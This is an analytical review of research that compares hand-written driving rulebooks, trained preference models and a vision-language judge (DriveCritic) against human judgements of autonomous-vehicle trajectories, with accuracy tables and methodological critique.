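| over 0.2, up to 0.4 | 146 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| over 0.4, up to 0.6 | 325 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| over 0.6, up to 0.8 | 268 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
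| over 0.8, up to 1 | 763 | 93.3% | 90.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

On the closest votes, all four models do little better than guessing, and in the next band they perform almost equally. The forest's lead over the rulebook comes mostly from the pairs on which people agreed. Where more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive, the forest's choice differed from the label on 6.7% of pairs (about 51), and the choice of the rulebook with its tree differed on 13.2% (about 101). Annotators hardly disagreed on these pairs, so their disagreement cannot explain many of the rulebook's 101 errors.

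Many of the trained models also produce a confidence score with each verdict, which gave some indication of which pairs were hard. Helou and colleagues found that these scores correlated with inter-annotator agreement, at 0.73 for the forest and 0.66 for logistic regression, although the models had learned only from "better" and "worse" labels, not the vote counts. A rulebook produces no such score. It leaves some pairs undecided, but people can have a clear preference on such a pair, as the left and right clearance example shows.

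### Where the models went wrong

The example pairs help to separate errors in the priority order from errors in the rules. In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred driving past a pedestrian who was off the road to changing lanes, but the rulebook counts driving past as a breach of the clearance rule. The rule probably requires too much distance, so changing the order of the rules would be the wrong fix.

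The result for the pair with a fast and a slow car near a pedestrian has a similar cause, because the faster car wins any comparison based on the clearance rule alone. In the crosswalk pair, the 14 scores do not record who had the right of way.

The trained models receive the same faulty scores but can partly compensate for them. If people often ignore breaches of the rule about pedestrians off the road, the fitted weight for that rule will be small. The rulebook gives the rule full priority however poorly its threshold matches people's judgements. Some of the forest's lead may therefore come from correcting badly calibrated rules, which an engineer could also do by adjusting the thresholds.

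The priority order causes the error in the pair where all 14 people accepted a slight breach of the correct-side rule to avoid passing much too close to a vehicle on the right. Swapping the correct-side and clearance rules would fix this pair, but the rulebook would then rank a long drive on the wrong side of the road above passing a few centimetres too close.

Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach below some threshold, which avoids that problem. If the threshold applied to each drive's own score, the rankings would also stay free of cycles, because the result would be a rulebook with more lenient rules. The cycle in the table of three drives arises because that tree applies its threshold to the difference between two drives. However, fitting the threshold to people's choices would make the rulebook partly a learned model.

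The trained models failed on the pair of drives in which the car hits a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the drive that hits the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive higher, because only hitting the pedestrian breaks its highest rule. Logistic regression and the forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable.

A weighted sum can make this mistake even when it gives pedestrian collisions a higher weight. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for pedestrian collision scores and 1 for vehicle collision scores. A pedestrian collision with a score of 1 then has a penalty of 2, and a vehicle collision with a score of 5 has a penalty of 5, so the sum ranks hitting the pedestrian as better. Raising the pedestrian weight to 10 would reverse this ranking, but a pedestrian collision with a score of 0.1 would still rank as better than the vehicle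 collision. If scores can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight ranks every pedestrian collision as worse than every vehicle collision.

The forest has no fixed penalties, but it needs enough examples. Collisions are much rarer in the data than clearance breaches, and pairs that compare a pedestrian collision with a vehicle collision must be rarer still.

### Whether a safety guarantee outweighs accuracy

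Helou and colleagues argue from this pair that accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so preferring to hit a pedestrian lowers a model's score no more than misjudging two small drifts out of lane. A rulebook that puts avoiding collisions first cannot prefer hitting the pedestrian if the violation scores are right. A trained model's parameters depend only on the data, which does not guarantee that the model will always rank collisions worst.

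The guarantee also holds for the rulebook with its tree. None of the incomparable rules concerns collisions, so the tree never determines whether a drive with a collision ranks above one without.

One example pair is weak evidence for a claim about whole classes of model. About 235 of the pairs (14%) contain a collision, and the number of these that each model misjudged would be better evidence. But the argument doesn't really depend on how often the trained models failed. Even a model that ranked all 235 correctly could misjudge the next one, so an engineer who needs assurance in advance has a reason to prefer a rule that holds by construction.

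*Safe preference learning* offers a more direct test of how ordinary learned models treat rule-breaking.

Safe preference learning covers methods that learn from people's choices but never rank a drive that breaks a given rule above one that keeps it. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method and compares it with two ordinary ones. Its example is a driver who prefers to roll slowly past a stop sign. A model that learns only from this driver's choices may learn to break the law.

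Their method starts with a traffic rule written as a formula in a formal language that describes how measurements change over time. The formula gives each drive a number that is positive if the drive keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The method then learns weights for the parts of the formula so that drives people prefer get higher numbers. Because the weights are all positive, they never change a number's sign, so a drive that breaks the rule always scores below every drive that keeps it.

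Eight people each judged 50 pairs of lawful drives in a stop-sign scenario and 50 in a pedestrian-crossing scenario. On pairs held out from training, the safe method's average accuracy for the stop sign was 77.0%, compared with 75.7% for a Bradley–Terry model and 76.7% for a support vector machine. For the pedestrian crossing, it was 91.4%, compared with 88.4% and 88.7%. In this small study, the safe method's guarantee did not reduce accuracy on lawful drives.

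Karagulle and colleagues then used one participant's choices at the stop sign to test the models on unlawful drives. After training only on lawful drives, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the lawful drive above an unlawful one in 40% of cases and the support vector machine did so in 31%, both worse than guessing. When the training data also included 50 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful drive, the figures rose to 87% and 100%. The safe method scored 100% both times, which its design guarantees.

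The results support Helou and colleagues on one point, since ordinary models can rank unsafe drives very badly when they have seen no examples of them. But the results also show that suitable training data can remove most or all of the observed errors. Helou and colleagues mention the related option of giving pairs with collisions more weight in training, but point out that their data already contained many such pairs. More examples make mistakes less frequent but don't rule them out.

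A guarantee of this kind doesn't require a fully hand-written priority order. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay's *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) has since introduced a more efficient way to compute the weights while keeping the guarantee, and applied it to robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

The method would need changes to be useful on the Reasonable Crowd data. Its guarantee applies when one drive follows the rules and the other breaks them, but only about 4% of the realizations in that data follow all 14 rules. The guarantee would not cover the choice between hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian, since both drives break a rule. An engineer could restrict the guarantee to collisions, or could compare drives on the collision rules first and use a trained model only when those rules do not separate them.

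Such a combination would keep the part of the rulebook that the safety argument justifies, but that argument does not justify the order of the lower rules. In the pair where all 14 people disagreed with the rulebook, ranking the correct side of the road above clearance did not make the rulebook's verdict safer, because passing much too close to another vehicle is also dangerous. Unless the rulebook's 101 or so errors on near-unanimous pairs are concentrated among the collisions, most of them cannot be justified on safety grounds.

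Strict priority has a drawback even among the rulebook's highest rules. The rulebook treats any contact with a pedestrian as worse than any collision with a vehicle, even if the contact is gentle and the collision is violent. Many people would probably accept a light brush against a pedestrian to prevent a crash that could kill people in the vehicles. A weighted sum can express that judgement, though its weights can be wrong.

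The trained models are easier to extend as the number of rules grows. Adding a rule to a logistic regression means adding one input and fitting the weights again, provided that the data contain enough breaches of the new rule. In a rulebook, someone has to consider how the new rule relates to every other rule. Helou and colleagues calculate that n rules involve n(n − 1)/2 such relations, which is 91 for 14 rules. If each relation can be "higher", "lower" or "incomparable", there are up to 3⁹¹ possible rulebooks, or about 10⁴³, although many would contradict themselves.

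Helou and colleagues expected that data would help to narrow the search, and they suggested future work on models that combine a priority order with something more flexible. They presented their rulebook as an example of how to assess and improve a rulebook against people's choices, not as the correct one. Its 78.4% in 2021 was a starting point, and Chang and colleagues have since reached 80.9% on the same judgements with a different rulebook.

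## ScenicRules: a new rulebook on the same judgements

In February 2026 Chang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Iowa State University, tested a new rulebook on the Reasonable Crowd votes. The test is part of ScenicRules, a software package that shows which driving rules a self-driving program breaks in simulated traffic. Because the package ranks programs with a rulebook, it needs evidence that people would rank them similarly. Chang and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the existing votes, as Helou and colleagues had done, and counted how often the new rulebook agreed with the resulting labels.

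### Nineteen rules

Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules from earlier work, including the 2021 study, and wrote each as a function that computes a violation score.

| Rules | What raises the score | Among the 14 rules of 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions with vulnerable road users, or with vehicles (2 rules) | more kinetic energy in the impact | yes |
| Stay in the drivable area | more of the car off the road, or the car further from it | yes |
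| Stay on the correct side of the road | more of the car on the wrong side, for longer | yes |
| Time to collision with vulnerable road users, or with vehicles (2 rules) | less time until an impact at the present speed | no |
| Acknowledge vulnerable road users ahead | too little braking on the way towards them | yes |
| Clearance from vulnerable road users on and off the road, and from vehicles in front, left and right (5 rules) | a larger shortfall at the closest moment | yes |
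| Speed limit | a higher peak speed above the limit | yes |
| Lane keeping | more time partly outside the lane | yes |
| Lane centring | more distance from the centreline, added up over the drive | no |
| Progress | a larger distance left to the destination | no |
| Comfort (3 rules) | more jerk, or more acceleration forwards or sideways | no |

Two of the 2021 rules have no counterpart here: yielding to vehicles with the right of way, and clearance from parked cars.

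For the drivable area, for example, Chang and colleagues add the square of the car's distance from the road to the area of the car that lies off the road. They include the distance because the area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so area alone would give a car just past the kerb the same score as one far out in a field.

Almost no car follows the centreline perfectly, so almost every drive scores above zero on the lane-centring rule. As a side effect, the rule gives the new rulebook a basis for comparing two drives that break none of the 14 rules of 2021.

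### Groups in place of single rules

Setting the priority between each pair of the 19 rules is tedious, and the result is hard to justify. Chang and colleagues instead sort the rules into seven groups by purpose and rank the groups. They call this a hierarchical rulebook. If one group ranks above another, every rule in it ranks above every rule in the other. The rules within each group form a smaller rulebook, where they may have equal rank or those protecting pedestrians and cyclists may come first.

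The default order, from the top, is:

1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users
2. road compliance rules, which keep the car where the road layout says it should be
3. safety-enhancing rules, whose breach is not an immediate danger but which make traffic safer and smoother
4. social interpretability rules, which make the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures against risks that may arise later
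6. the progress rule and the passenger comfort rules, which are two separate groups

An engineer can adapt the order to the situation by moving whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, progress might rank above road compliance, so that the ambulance may drive against traffic. A car with weak brakes needs more room, so the precautionary and safety-enhancing groups might move up. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. That choice puts comfort above keeping to the correct side of the road, which reverses the default order.

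The test used only the 15 rules in the first five groups, leaving out progress and comfort. Chang and colleagues argue that including progress and comfort would not have lowered the accuracy, since they rank last. This is right if a pair without a verdict counts as a miss. A rule at the bottom only matters when two drives tie on every rule above it, so adding it could produce a right or wrong verdict where there was none, but could not change an existing verdict.

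### Accuracy against the 2021 models

With default thresholds, the new rulebook scored 80.9 ± 1.8%. The 2021 figures were 78.4% for the old rulebook with its tree, 79.1% for logistic regression and 82.3% for the random forest. The gain over the old rulebook is about 42 of the 1,682 pairs, and it is more notable because only the old rulebook used a tree trained on the votes.

The comparison with the trained models is uneven because Chang and colleagues reused the 2021 figures for the forest and the regression and did not retrain either model on the violation scores from the new rules. Better scores might have helped a forest as much as they helped the rulebook, or more. The 2026 test therefore shows that a rulebook with new rules can come close to a forest with old ones, but not which would do better if both had the new rules.

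Nor does the test separate the causes of the rulebook's own improvement, because the rules, their scoring and their order all changed at once.

### Searching for better thresholds

Many rules contain a number that someone has to choose, such as how much room to leave beside another vehicle. In a priority order, this number determines both what counts as a breach and how often the lower rules have any influence.

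Suppose a rule requires 1 metre of clearance, and two drives pass at 1.2 and 1.5 metres. Neither falls short, so both score zero and the lower rules decide between them. If the designer raises the requirement to 2 metres, the shortfalls become 0.8 and 0.5 metres, so the drive that leaves more room wins and the lower rules no longer matter. For two drives that pass at 0.4 and 0.7 metres, the change doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds 1 metre to both shortfalls. A very high requirement would turn the rule into "always keep as far away as possible", and the lower rules would almost never matter.

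The search that Chang and colleagues use to set the thresholds starts at the top for this reason:

1. Sort the rules so that each comes after all the rules that outrank it.
2. Take the highest rule that has a threshold and try every value on a fixed list, leaving all other thresholds alone.
3. For each value, measure how often the whole rulebook agrees with the human labels, and keep the value with the highest agreement.
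4. Go on to the next rule down, and stop after the last one.

The method is called greedy because it takes the best choice at each step and never revisits it. With ten thresholds and five candidate values for each, it needs 50 evaluations, whereas trying every combination would need almost 10 million. However, it sets each high rule while the lower ones still have their default values, so it can miss a value that would have been better once the lower rules had changed.

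Chang and colleagues ran the search on the same five-fold split and 10 random seeds as the 2021 study. According to the ScenicRules evaluation guide, the search uses only the training data, so the 81.8 ± 2.0% result is a score on unseen scenarios, like the scores of the 2021 models. That is 0.9 percentage points, or about 15 pairs, above the untuned result. Either the default thresholds were already close to the best ones for these votes, or the search missed better combinations.

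### How many orders there are

Priorities are harder to search than thresholds because there are so many possible orders. Most of the combinations in Helou and colleagues' upper limit of 3⁹¹ for 14 rules are inconsistent, however. Counting the same way for three rules gives 27 combinations, of which only 19 are consistent. Two of the other eight are cycles, and in the remaining six, one rule outranks a second, which outranks a third, but the first and third are incomparable.

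The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the number of consistent orders for larger numbers of rules in entry *A001035*. For 14 rules there are about 9.8 × 10²². A computer checking a billion orders a second would need about three million years to go through them. Chang and colleagues give "more than 10³⁵" for their 19 rules, which is cautious, since OEIS lists 2.4 × 10³⁵ for 18. Going from 17 to 18 rules multiplies the count by nearly 2,000, so the count for 19 is probably above 10³⁸. All these counts exclude orders in which two rules have equal rank, so the totals would be higher with them included.

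Grouping the rules keeps the number of possible rankings small. Seven groups can be strictly ranked in 5,040 ways, and the five groups in the test can be ranked in 120. If the safety-critical group always ranks first, 24 of those 120 remain.

### Swapping groups

Chang and colleagues also wrote a greedy search for the order of the groups. It starts from the default order and measures its agreement with a set of human labels. It then measures the agreement after swapping each pair of groups, undoing each swap before trying the next. If any swap improved the agreement, the search adopts the best one and begins another round from the new order. It stops when no swap in a round improves the agreement.

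A more conservative version swaps only adjacent groups in the ranking. It suits a designer who trusts the default order and wants to stay near it. But it can get stuck, because moving a group up two places takes two swaps, and the search makes the first only if that swap alone improves the agreement.

They ran both versions of the greedy search on each of the 92 scenarios separately, keeping the safety-critical group at the top. Accuracy rose to 85.08% with neighbouring swaps and 85.97% with free swaps. Trying every possible order also gave 85.97%, so the search with free swaps had found the best result available, and it needed only two rounds. But four movable groups have only 24 possible orders, and each round tries six swaps, so this is an easy test of the method, whose speed would matter more with many groups.

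### Why 86% is not a prediction

Both figures are higher than the forest's 82.3%, but they are not comparable with it, because the forest had to predict labels in scenarios it had not seen. A scenario's own order has to be chosen using that scenario's labels. Chang and colleagues mention the five-fold split only for the thresholds and don't describe holding back any pairs to test the orders. The scenario-specific orders were therefore almost certainly scored on the same labels used to choose them.

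Scoring this way cannot lower the accuracy, because the default order is one of the 24 and the best of them does at least as well in every scenario. Accuracy would probably rise even if a single order were right in every scenario and all the disagreement came from chance, since a scenario has only about 18 pairs and one of the 24 orders is likely to fit the chance variation in them a little better. The whole rise from 80.97%, the untuned score on the full dataset, to 85.97% is about 84 pairs, or less than one extra pair per scenario.

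Chang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on the context. That may well be true, but these numbers would look much the same if it were not. A fairer test would choose the order using some of a scenario's pairs and score it on others. Another would find a feature, such as pedestrians walking towards the car, that predicts the right order in a new scenario. A car on the road would need such a feature, because it would have no human votes on the situation it faces.

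The 85.97% figure is the highest share of labels that the rulebook can match by reordering its groups, with the safety-critical group kept on top and the rules and thresholds otherwise unchanged. This limit holds even if each scenario gets its own order, chosen with full knowledge of the labels. The rulebook would still get about 236 pairs wrong. Chang and colleagues attribute much of its error to disagreement among people, but the order of rules within a group, the scoring of the rules and the use of strict priority could all contribute.

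### The pedestrians who approach the car

One scenario, in which several pedestrians come close to the car, shows what reordering the rule groups can and cannot fix. The default rulebook ranks a drive higher if it moves away from them, for example by changing lanes, because clearance belongs to the safety-enhancing group, which ranks above social interpretability. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, because the pedestrians, not the car, had closed the gap.

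Invented scores can illustrate the conflict, assuming that lane keeping belongs to the social interpretability group, as the example implies, and that neither drive breaks a safety-critical or road compliance rule.

| Drive | Clearance shortfall (m) | Time steps outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| holds its course | 0.6 | 0 |
| changes lanes | 0.1 | 20 |

Under the default order, clearance is the deciding rule, and the lane change ranks higher. The search for this scenario moved social interpretability above the safety-enhancing group. Lane keeping then becomes the deciding rule, and the car that holds its course ranks higher, as people preferred.

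The new order would work poorly in other situations. If the pedestrians were standing still at the edge of the lane, and the car could either pass 0.1 metres from them or briefly move over, the rulebook would rank the close pass higher because lane keeping comes first.

Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing breaches the car causes from breaches others cause. If the clearance rule counted only the car's own approach, both drives in the table might score zero on it. Lane keeping would then decide between them under the default order, and the standing pedestrians would still be protected. The fault in this scenario seems to lie in the clearance rule, but the search corrected it by changing the order, which was all it could change.

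### What happens when a rule is reworded

A rule such as "stay on the correct side of the road" can become a formula in several reasonable ways. Chang and colleagues tried three alternatives to their own formulas, one at a time, on the whole dataset:

| Version of the rules | Accuracy | Changed preferences | Changed deciding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Vehicle clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
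| Vehicle clearance: define front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side: check the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Adding up the shortfalls should matter in principle. A car that comes 0.5 metres too close for one time step has a larger maximum shortfall than a car that stays 0.2 metres too close for ten, but a smaller sum (0.5 against 2.0). Such cases are rare in these data.

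Defining left and right by the car's heading hardly affected which drive won, but it changed the rule that decided the outcome in 251 pairs, or 15% of the total. Many of these changes probably replace one clearance rule with another, as when a vehicle that used to count as "in front" now counts as "on the left". They still matter because a main argument for rulebooks is that an engineer can explain each verdict by naming the rule behind it. In these pairs, the explanation depends on a technical definition of left and right that few people would think to ask about.

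Checking only the car's centre had the largest effect on accuracy. A car 1.8 metres wide can be 0.9 metres over the centre line before its centre crosses. The reworded rule ignores all such breaches and leaves the decision to lower-priority rules. It changed 69 preferences and lowered accuracy by about two points, which is almost as large as the gap between the new rulebook and the old one.

Helou and colleagues based their proposal to ignore small breaches of a high-ranking rule on one pair in which the car moved slightly onto the wrong side. Checking the car's centre is a crude version of that proposal, with a tolerance of half the car's width, and it made the rulebook agree with people less often. People apparently mind a partial crossing more than that pair suggests. A smaller tolerance, fitted to the votes, might still help.

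### Pairs without a verdict

The new rulebook has no decision tree to fall back on, so its accuracy depends on how the program counts pairs it cannot rank. Its comparison function, documented in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks*, can return larger, smaller, equal or noncomparable. The evaluation guide lists "incomparable" pairs as a separate count and defines accuracy as the percentage of human-decided pairs that the rulebook predicts correctly, but it does not specify whether an incomparable pair counts as an error.

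The program seems to have kept all the pairs in the total, including undecided ones. The four published accuracies in the table above and the two scenario-specific ones all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 1,682, five exactly and the original 80.97% to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If the program had dropped undecided pairs, the totals would have been smaller and would probably have varied from test to test.

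The six preferences that changed when the shortfalls were added up also suggest that undecided pairs were counted as misses. The number of correct pairs fell by one, from 1,362 to 1,361. If all six had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the number could only have moved by an even amount. At least one change must therefore have left the count unaffected, as would happen if a wrong verdict became a missing one and both counted as misses. If so, the 80.9% score is slightly harsh, because a coin toss would get about half the undecided pairs right. This is inferred from rounded figures and could be checked against the program's source code.

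### How independent the new rulebook was

Chang and colleagues describe their rulebook as designed independently of the dataset. This is true of the 80.9% in the narrow sense that no program fitted anything to the votes. But unlike the experts of 2021, Chang and colleagues could have seen the votes, which by 2026 had been public for almost five years. Helou and colleagues had also published a list of cases where their rules and priorities disagreed with people, and Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn is an author of both papers. Knowing where the earlier rulebook failed could have helped Chang and colleagues write a better one for the same test.

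Little in the new rulebook suggests that this was deliberate. Two of the best-documented failures of 2021 remain. The default order still places the correct side of the road above clearance from vehicles, and it still favours changing lanes to get away from pedestrians. The set also lacks the crosswalk rule that Helou and colleagues had identified as missing. They had also wanted the required distance from pedestrians to grow faster with speed, but the new clearance formulas use a fixed distance, and speed enters through the separate rules on time to collision.

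The choice of wording also suggests that Chang and colleagues were not adjusting their rules to the votes. Defining front, left and right by the car's heading would have given 81.63%, but they kept the version that scored lower.

The votes may also have influenced the rulebook less deliberately, which is harder to rule out. Twelve of the 15 tested rules have counterparts in the 2021 set, and such rules had already been reported to predict these votes well. Tuning the thresholds helped only a little, which could be because the defaults were well judged or because they came from people familiar with these drives. New votes from other annotators, on other roads, would distinguish these explanations and also test the trained models outside the simulator they learned from.

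## DriveCritic: a rule-based score against a trained judge on disputed pairs

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses new human judgements, and recordings of real traffic instead of a simulator. It tests a hand-written formula, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), against a vision-language model (VLM) that Song and colleagues trained to judge pairs of drives. A VLM takes images and text and answers in text. On 1,166 test pairs, the formula agreed with the human label 41.4% of the time and the trained VLM 76.0%. The formula did worse than chance because Song and colleagues drew the pairs from situations where it gives human drivers low marks.

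### The EPDMS formula

EPDMS belongs to NAVSIM, a public benchmark for programs that plan a car's path from camera images. The program proposes a trajectory, the car's path over the next four seconds, and EPDMS scores it using a map and the positions of other road users. A trajectory together with its scene is a realization in the sense used so far. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define nine sub-scores and combine them. Apart from a correction described further down, the formula is

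EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

| Sub-score | What it checks | Possible values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | no collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplied |
| DAC | staying in the drivable area | 0 or 1 | multiplied |
| DDC | driving in the right direction | 0, ½ or 1 | multiplied |
| TLC | obeying traffic lights | 0 or 1 | multiplied |
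| TTC | enough time before a possible collision | 0 or 1 | weight 5 |
| EP | progress along the route | 0 to 1 | weight 5 |
| LK | keeping to the lane | 0 or 1 | weight 2 |
| HC, EC | smooth motion (2 checks) | 0 or 1 | weight 2 each |

A sub-score of 1 means that the car kept the rule, so higher is better, unlike with violation scores.

The multiplied checks in EPDMS resemble the top rules of a rulebook, because a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. But a rulebook can still rank two drives that both break a top rule, while under EPDMS a drive that runs a red light and one that hits a pedestrian can tie at 0.

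Half marks weaken the priority further. A car with half marks for collisions and full marks for everything else scores 0.5. A car that passes all four multiplied checks, but makes no progress and fails the time-to-collision check, scores 6/16, or about 0.38. The formula therefore ranks the car that had the collision higher, whereas a rulebook with collisions at the top would rank it lower.

The other five sub-scores form a weighted sum. Failing the lane-keeping check removes 2/16 of the score, the same as losing 0.4 of progress. A rulebook that ranks lane keeping above progress would not allow this trade. EPDMS is therefore closer in form to a reward model than to a rulebook, except that engineers chose its weights instead of fitting them to people's choices.

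Cao and colleagues tested the score against a longer, interactive simulation, not human judgement. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.89 across 83 planning programs. The simulator did not support the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended comfort (EC) checks, so the researchers left them out. Lane keeping is central to DriveCritic.

### Pairs drawn from low-scoring human drives

Trained operators drove the cars in the NAVSIM recordings, so Song and colleagues expected the driving to score close to 1. It averaged 0.90 on their test data. Scores on the collision and drivable-area checks were almost perfect, but progress and lane keeping averaged only 0.87 each.

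Both sub-scores use fixed thresholds. A car fails lane keeping if it is more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for more than 2 seconds, whatever the reason. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner would cover in the same scene, capped at 1. Song and colleagues found that drivers in low-scoring scenes often had good reasons for what they did, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or holding back out of caution.

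They then built 5,730 pairs from such scenes, 4,564 for training and 1,166 for testing. Each pair contains the human trajectory and an artificial one from a large fixed list, selected so that the sub-scores conflict in a particular way:

| Kind of pair | Human trajectory | Artificial trajectory | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | leaves the lane, progress at least 0.88 | keeps the lane, progress at least 0.2 lower | 663, including mirrored pairs |
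| The same, mirrored | keeps the lane, progress at most 0.75 | leaves the lane, progress at least 0.2 higher | – |
| Progress only | progress at most 0.75 | progress at least 0.2 higher | 503 |

All the other sub-scores are perfect. Song and colleagues added the mirrored pairs so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the car that leaves its lane.

No pair involves a collision or a red light, so the test does not address Helou and colleagues' safety argument for a rulebook, which concerned collisions.

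### How the judge works

The judge is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available VLM with 7 billion parameters. For each pair it receives:

- a picture joined together from the three front cameras
- a map of the scene from above, drawn once with each trajectory
- the car's speed, acceleration and route instruction (left, right or straight on)
- the progress and lane-keeping sub-scores of both trajectories

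It writes out some reasoning and then names trajectory A or B. Like the random forest of 2021, it can produce cycles.

Song and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they gave GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, 1,100 training pairs with the correct answers and asked it to write reasoning that led to those answers. They then trained the judge to produce similar text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge answered each training pair eight times. Answers received rewards for matching the label and using the required format, and training made the better-rewarded answers more likely.

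The untrained model scored 48.0%. The first training stage raised this to 64.5%, and the second raised it to 76.0%. With reinforcement learning but without the first stage, the model scored 46.4%, although that run used an older algorithm.

The judge's written reasoning is a weaker explanation than the deciding rule in a rulebook. The judge learned its style of reasoning from text that GPT-5 wrote to fit answers GPT-5 already had, so the judge's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

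### The results

| Method | Trained on these pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | no | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | no | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | no | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | no | 55.2% |
| Image classifier | yes | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | yes | 76.0% |

The image classifier is a conventional neural network that takes as input the camera picture, the maps, the car's motion and the sub-scores, and outputs a choice without any text. Song and colleagues give it 63.1% on their project page, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

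They also swapped trajectories A and B in every test pair. DriveCritic's accuracy hardly changed, at 76.5%, but it chose the same trajectory both times in only 81.8% of pairs. In the other 18.2%, about 212 pairs, it must have been right in one order and wrong in the other, so it was right in both orders on only about 67% of all pairs. The classifier kept its choice in 55.8% of pairs, barely more than random guessing would. EPDMS scores each trajectory separately, so the order cannot affect it.

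### How the selection lowers the formula's score

In a progress-only pair, the two trajectories differ on a single sub-score, and the artificial one always has the higher value, so EPDMS always ranks it first. The human label favours the artificial trajectory in 199 of these 503 pairs, so EPDMS is correct on only 39.6% of them. Its overall accuracy of 41.4% corresponds to 483 correct pairs, so it must be correct on 284 of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs, or 42.8%.

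Changing the weights could improve the formula's accuracy only on the second group. As long as more progress counts as better, the formula will get 304 of the progress-only pairs wrong. Even if it got every other pair right, its accuracy would be 73.9%, below DriveCritic's. A rulebook using the same nine sub-scores would have the same limit, whatever their order of priority.

The formula fails on these pairs because none of its sub-scores records a reason to go slowly. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may be obvious in the camera picture but change none of the nine sub-scores. The rulebook and the trained models of 2021 shared the same inputs, but DriveCritic has more information than EPDMS. It also uses that information differently, and the test does not separate the effects of these two differences.

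A logistic regression trained on the sub-scores alone would have been a useful addition, but its result would need careful interpretation. It could reach 60.4% on the progress-only pairs by learning to prefer less progress, which works on these pairs only because Song and colleagues looked for scenes where a human had driven slowly.

The 41.4% therefore does not estimate how often EPDMS agrees with people in general. Song and colleagues present their data as a pilot set of hard cases, and the test shows that such cases exist and that the formula handles them badly. Measuring how common they are in ordinary driving would require a sample of pairs chosen without looking at the sub-scores.

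### Always choosing the human trajectory

The selection of pairs also affects how to read the judge's 76.0% accuracy. Always choosing the human trajectory would match 912 of the 1,166 labels (78.2%), while DriveCritic matched about 886. The labels mark the human trajectory as preferred in 608 of the 663 lane-against-progress pairs (91.7%) and in 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60.4%).

Always choosing the human trajectory serves only as a baseline for the test. Song and colleagues do not tell the judge which trajectory is human, and they assign the labels A and B at random. A program that evaluates new trajectories also has no human one to choose. But a model that could recognise human driving could reach 76% without weighing lane keeping against progress.

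The judge's inputs make this partly possible. It receives the lane-keeping and progress sub-scores, and in every progress-only pair both cars keep their lane and the human one has the lower progress score. In the other pairs, the sub-scores often don't show which trajectory is human, but an artificial trajectory from a fixed list may fit the bends of a particular road less naturally than a path someone drove.

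The training labels also encouraged the judge to look for such signs. Song and colleagues labelled the human trajectory as better in all 2,626 lane-against-progress training pairs without having anyone judge them, because it was nearly always judged better in the test set. The judge could therefore answer correctly on more than half of the training data just by recognising the human trajectory.

Song and colleagues report only the total, though separate results for the two kinds of pair would help to show what the judge learned. Since the total is below 912, the judge must have done worse than the simple rule on at least one kind. A stronger test would use pairs of two artificial trajectories, or two human ones from drivers who handled the same situation differently.

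### The correction for human rule-breaking

Cao and colleagues ignore a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. Their example is a car that briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. The formula that Song and colleagues use omits this correction. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the correction changes the program's sub-score to 1 if the human's is 0. It applies to every sub-score except extended comfort. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores from older NAVSIM code, which lacked the correction.

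The correction would change many verdicts in DriveCritic. Suppose the human trajectory leaves the lane and has a progress score of 0.95, while the artificial trajectory keeps the lane and has a progress score of 0.65. Without the correction, the human trajectory scores (9 + 4.75 + 0)/16, or 0.86, and the artificial one scores (9 + 3.25 + 2)/16, or 0.89. With the correction, both get full marks for lane keeping, so the human trajectory scores 0.98 and the artificial one still scores 0.89.

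The same would happen in every unmirrored lane-against-progress pair, because the human always makes more progress in these. Song and colleagues do not report how many pairs are mirrored, so the effect on the 41.4% is unknown but could be large. The progress-only pairs would hardly change, because the correction applies to progress only if the human's score is exactly 0.

Comparing the judge with the corrected formula would not be fair either, because the formula uses the human's driving to decide which rules to apply. Cao and colleagues also warn that the correction may hide real failures, since human drivers make mistakes too.

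### One annotator

The main author of the DriveCritic paper labelled this whole test set alone, whereas a crowd judged the 2021 pairs. Song and colleagues chose a single annotator for consistency and describe that person as an expert with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. The annotator refined a written guideline while labelling, and all the labels were later checked to make sure they followed it.

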